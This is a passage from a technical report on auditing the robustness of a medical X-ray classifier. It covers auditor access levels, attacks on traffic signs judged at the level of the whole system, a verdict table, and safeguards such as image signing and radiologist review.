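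Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to documentation, code, data and the developer's internal test results. With this access, an auditor can trace labels to their source, look for poisoned images and find overlap between training and test sets. If the developers recorded the classifier's answer to every X-ray from the new scanner, the auditor can also recalculate the 88 per cent. But an auditor who cannot run the model cannot try a stronger attack, so having only documents and data limits the evidence of adversarial robustness more than the evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

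*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that query access alone is not enough. Developers often resist giving more access because they fear leaks. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters, or having them work on the developer's premises.

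According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers can often only query a system, while internal teams may see everything. But outsiders and users notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. A report should state the auditor's level of access next to each conclusion, because "we found no successful attack" is much weaker evidence from someone who could only send queries.

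### From the model to the whole system

Both results for the X-ray classifier describe only the model that reads the image files. Patients also depend on the scanner, the archive, the software that displays the answer and the radiologist who acts on it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error to judge overall risk from one component in isolation. They write about companies that build the most capable AI models, but the mistake is just as easy to make with a classifier. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, similarly find that current red teaming focuses mostly on flaws in individual models.

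Road signs show how far the two levels can differ. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts an attack on a system as successful only if the model's mistake affects later components and ends in a system failure. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that all earlier research on hiding stop signs from driverless cars had counted the video frames in which the detector missed the sign, without checking whether the car would then drive through the junction.

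Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent. In the new tests, two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked every time and the other 28 had no effect, giving an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent.

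One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign, once they have detected it, until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker then has to fool the detector at every moment when it could register the sign. To make a false sign appear, the attacker has to succeed only once. If the detector has n independent chances and the attack works on each with probability p, the chances of success are:

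Hiding a sign: pⁿ

Making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 chances, a hiding attack that works on 90 per cent of frames succeeds against the system only 12 per cent of the time, while an appearing attack that works on 10 per cent of frames succeeds 88 per cent of the time. A tester who looked only at frames would rate the hiding attack as much more dangerous. Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that testing the model alone can overstate or understate an attack's threat to the system.

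For the X-ray system, the developers should follow a sample of images from the scanner to the radiologist's written finding and count how often a classifier error changes the diagnosis. Owotogbe and colleagues also require auditors to reproduce suspected failures across the parts involved and to list any interactions they could not test. If another company owns the archive and refuses access, the report should state this.

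### The verdict on the X-ray classifier

The developers can now set out their conclusions.

| | Claim about shift | Claim about attack |
|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 85% accuracy on the fourth hospital's new scanner | At least 50% robust accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to two grey levels |
| Result | 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86 to 90 | At most 31% and at least 22% on the test X-rays |
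| Verdict | Supported, for this scanner only | Refuted |
| Must appear beside the verdict | 70% accuracy for bedridden patients | The attacker knows the model's parameters |
| Not covered | Other scanners and hospitals, altered images | Other kinds of alteration, X-rays from the fourth hospital |

The developers tested only one new scanner, so the 88 per cent does not show that the classifier works on new scanners in general. A hospital with a different machine needs its own sample. The refutation, at 31 per cent, is firmer than the pass, because no further testing of the same model on the same X-rays can raise that figure. The 88 per cent could become out of date if something changes at the hospital.

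Averaging the two scores into a single robustness score can hide differences that matter to a buyer. The first classifier scores 88 per cent on the new scanner and 31 per cent under attack, an average of 59.5. Another classifier could have the same average by scoring 60 per cent on the new scanner and 59 per cent under attack, but it would fail the claim about shift and pass the claim about attack. A hospital with a well-protected archive would choose the first classifier because it does better on the new scanner.

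The average doesn't describe any realistic set of patients either. Even if robust accuracy were the same at the fourth hospital, the classifier would be right on 59.5 per cent of X-rays only if attackers altered half of them. If they altered one in 1,000, it would be right on about 87.9 per cent. A weighted average would need an estimate of how often attacks happen, which nobody has. The average is also neither an upper limit, like the 31, nor an estimate with a margin on both sides, like the 88.

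### What the developers can do about the failed claim

The developers could retrain the classifier to resist attack, but they would then have to repeat every test, including those on the new scanner. They also have three options that leave the model unchanged.

They can restrict who can submit images. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, note that hackers or malware can tamper with medical images after gaining unauthorised access. The hospital could limit access to the archive and have the scanner sign each image cryptographically, so that the classifier rejects any image that was altered afterwards or that the scanner never signed. Robust accuracy would still be at most 31 per cent, so the report would need separate evidence that the controls work, such as a penetration test result. Staff who control the scanner or its signing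 key could still bypass these controls.

The hospital can add human review. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch many attacks that use faint noise, because the experts can still see whether the disease is present and the AI's answer doesn't match what they see. A radiologist who reads the X-ray before seeing the classifier's answer should therefore be a good safeguard against changes of two grey levels.

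Review is much weaker when an attacker alters the visible signs of disease. Zhou and colleagues used AI to insert cancers into mammograms or remove them, and the altered images fooled a diagnostic model on 69.1 per cent of the cases it had previously got right. Five radiologists each recognised between 29 and 71 per cent of the altered images. Showing them examples of altered images did not reliably help, and two of the five were worse at recognising real images afterwards.

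Studies of chest X-rays support the same conclusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to pick out images made by general-purpose AI models. The radiologists caught 45.0 per cent of these images overall, but only 34.0 per cent of those the AI had built from a real X-ray. In a study by Tordjman and colleagues, described in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, 17 radiologists spotted 41 per cent of synthetic X-rays without prompting and 75 per cent once they knew some were present.

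However, a warning to watch for fakes would also lead radiologists to suspect genuine X-rays. The four radiologists in the 2026 study judged 7.6 per cent of real X-rays to be synthetic. If ten of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays were fakes built from real images, its radiologists would catch three or four and, at that rate, wrongly suspect about 760 genuine ones. They would do better to make their own diagnosis and compare it with earlier images and the patient's notes.

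Human review also needs its own test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists drift detection, red teaming and human fallback as separate checks for Article 15. It classes the first two as tests and human fallback as a control, which the assessor checks by confirming that a mechanism exists. Confirming that a radiologist is available doesn't show that they will overrule the classifier when it is wrong. The developers could test this by giving radiologists a mixture of altered and unaltered X-rays with the classifier's answers, and measuring how often the final diagnosis is right.

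Finally, the developers can narrow the claim. The certificates prove a robust accuracy of at least 22 per cent on the test X-rays, but no hospital would find such a low figure useful. A claim with a budget of one grey level might pass, but the developers would have to test it on fresh X-rays because they would have chosen the budget after seeing the first results. The most honest option is to withdraw the claim and state in the instructions that the classifier does not resist deliberately altered images. In the EU, the provider would still have a legal duty to make the system resilient to attack.

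The claim about shift may need narrowing too. Without the bedridden patients, the classifier's accuracy on the new scanner is 90 per cent. The hospital could use the classifier only for patients who can stand, and have radiologists read the other patients' images unaided until the developers have improved it.

The hospital should probably withdraw the claim about attack, sign images at the scanner and have a radiologist read each X-ray independently. Signing lets the hospital detect images altered in the archive, and the independent reading also protects patients from the classifier's ordinary errors.

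### Signs of a weak report

Some weaknesses are visible without repeating any tests.

| Sign | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Noise tests offered as evidence against attackers | Random changes seldom include the harmful ones that an attacker would look for | An attack designed for this system |
| Attack tests offered as evidence about new sites | Tiny changes to old images do not reproduce a new scanner or different patients | Labelled data from the new site |
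| No threat model | "Resists attack" could refer to a stranger with ten queries or an insider with the parameters | The attacker's aim, knowledge and permitted changes |
| One attack only | The first attack left the X-ray classifier 61% accurate, and two together left it 31% | Several attacks, with an image counted as safe only if it withstands all of them |
| No date for retesting | The system and its surroundings change, but the printed figure does not | A date, and a list of events that end the result's validity sooner |

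A report with none of these faults can still describe the wrong model. Owotogbe and colleagues require the report to identify the system and model it covers. For the X-ray classifier, a reviewer should compare a hash of the parameters the developers tested with a hash of the parameters the hospital has installed.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, though one of their respondents warned against reassessing after every minor change. The report therefore has to name the changes that require reassessment, which differ between the two kinds of robustness.

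The result for the new scanner should lapse when the scanner's software changes, when the mix of patients changes markedly, or when the radiologists' monthly checks suggest that accuracy has fallen below 85 per cent. If none of these happens, the developers might repeat the full test after a year. A claim of resistance that rests on failed attacks needs review whenever researchers publish a stronger attack, even if nothing at the hospital has changed. New attacks do not affect a certificate, but it lapses as soon as anyone changes the model. The refuted claim needs no retest until the developers change the classifier or the way it processes images.
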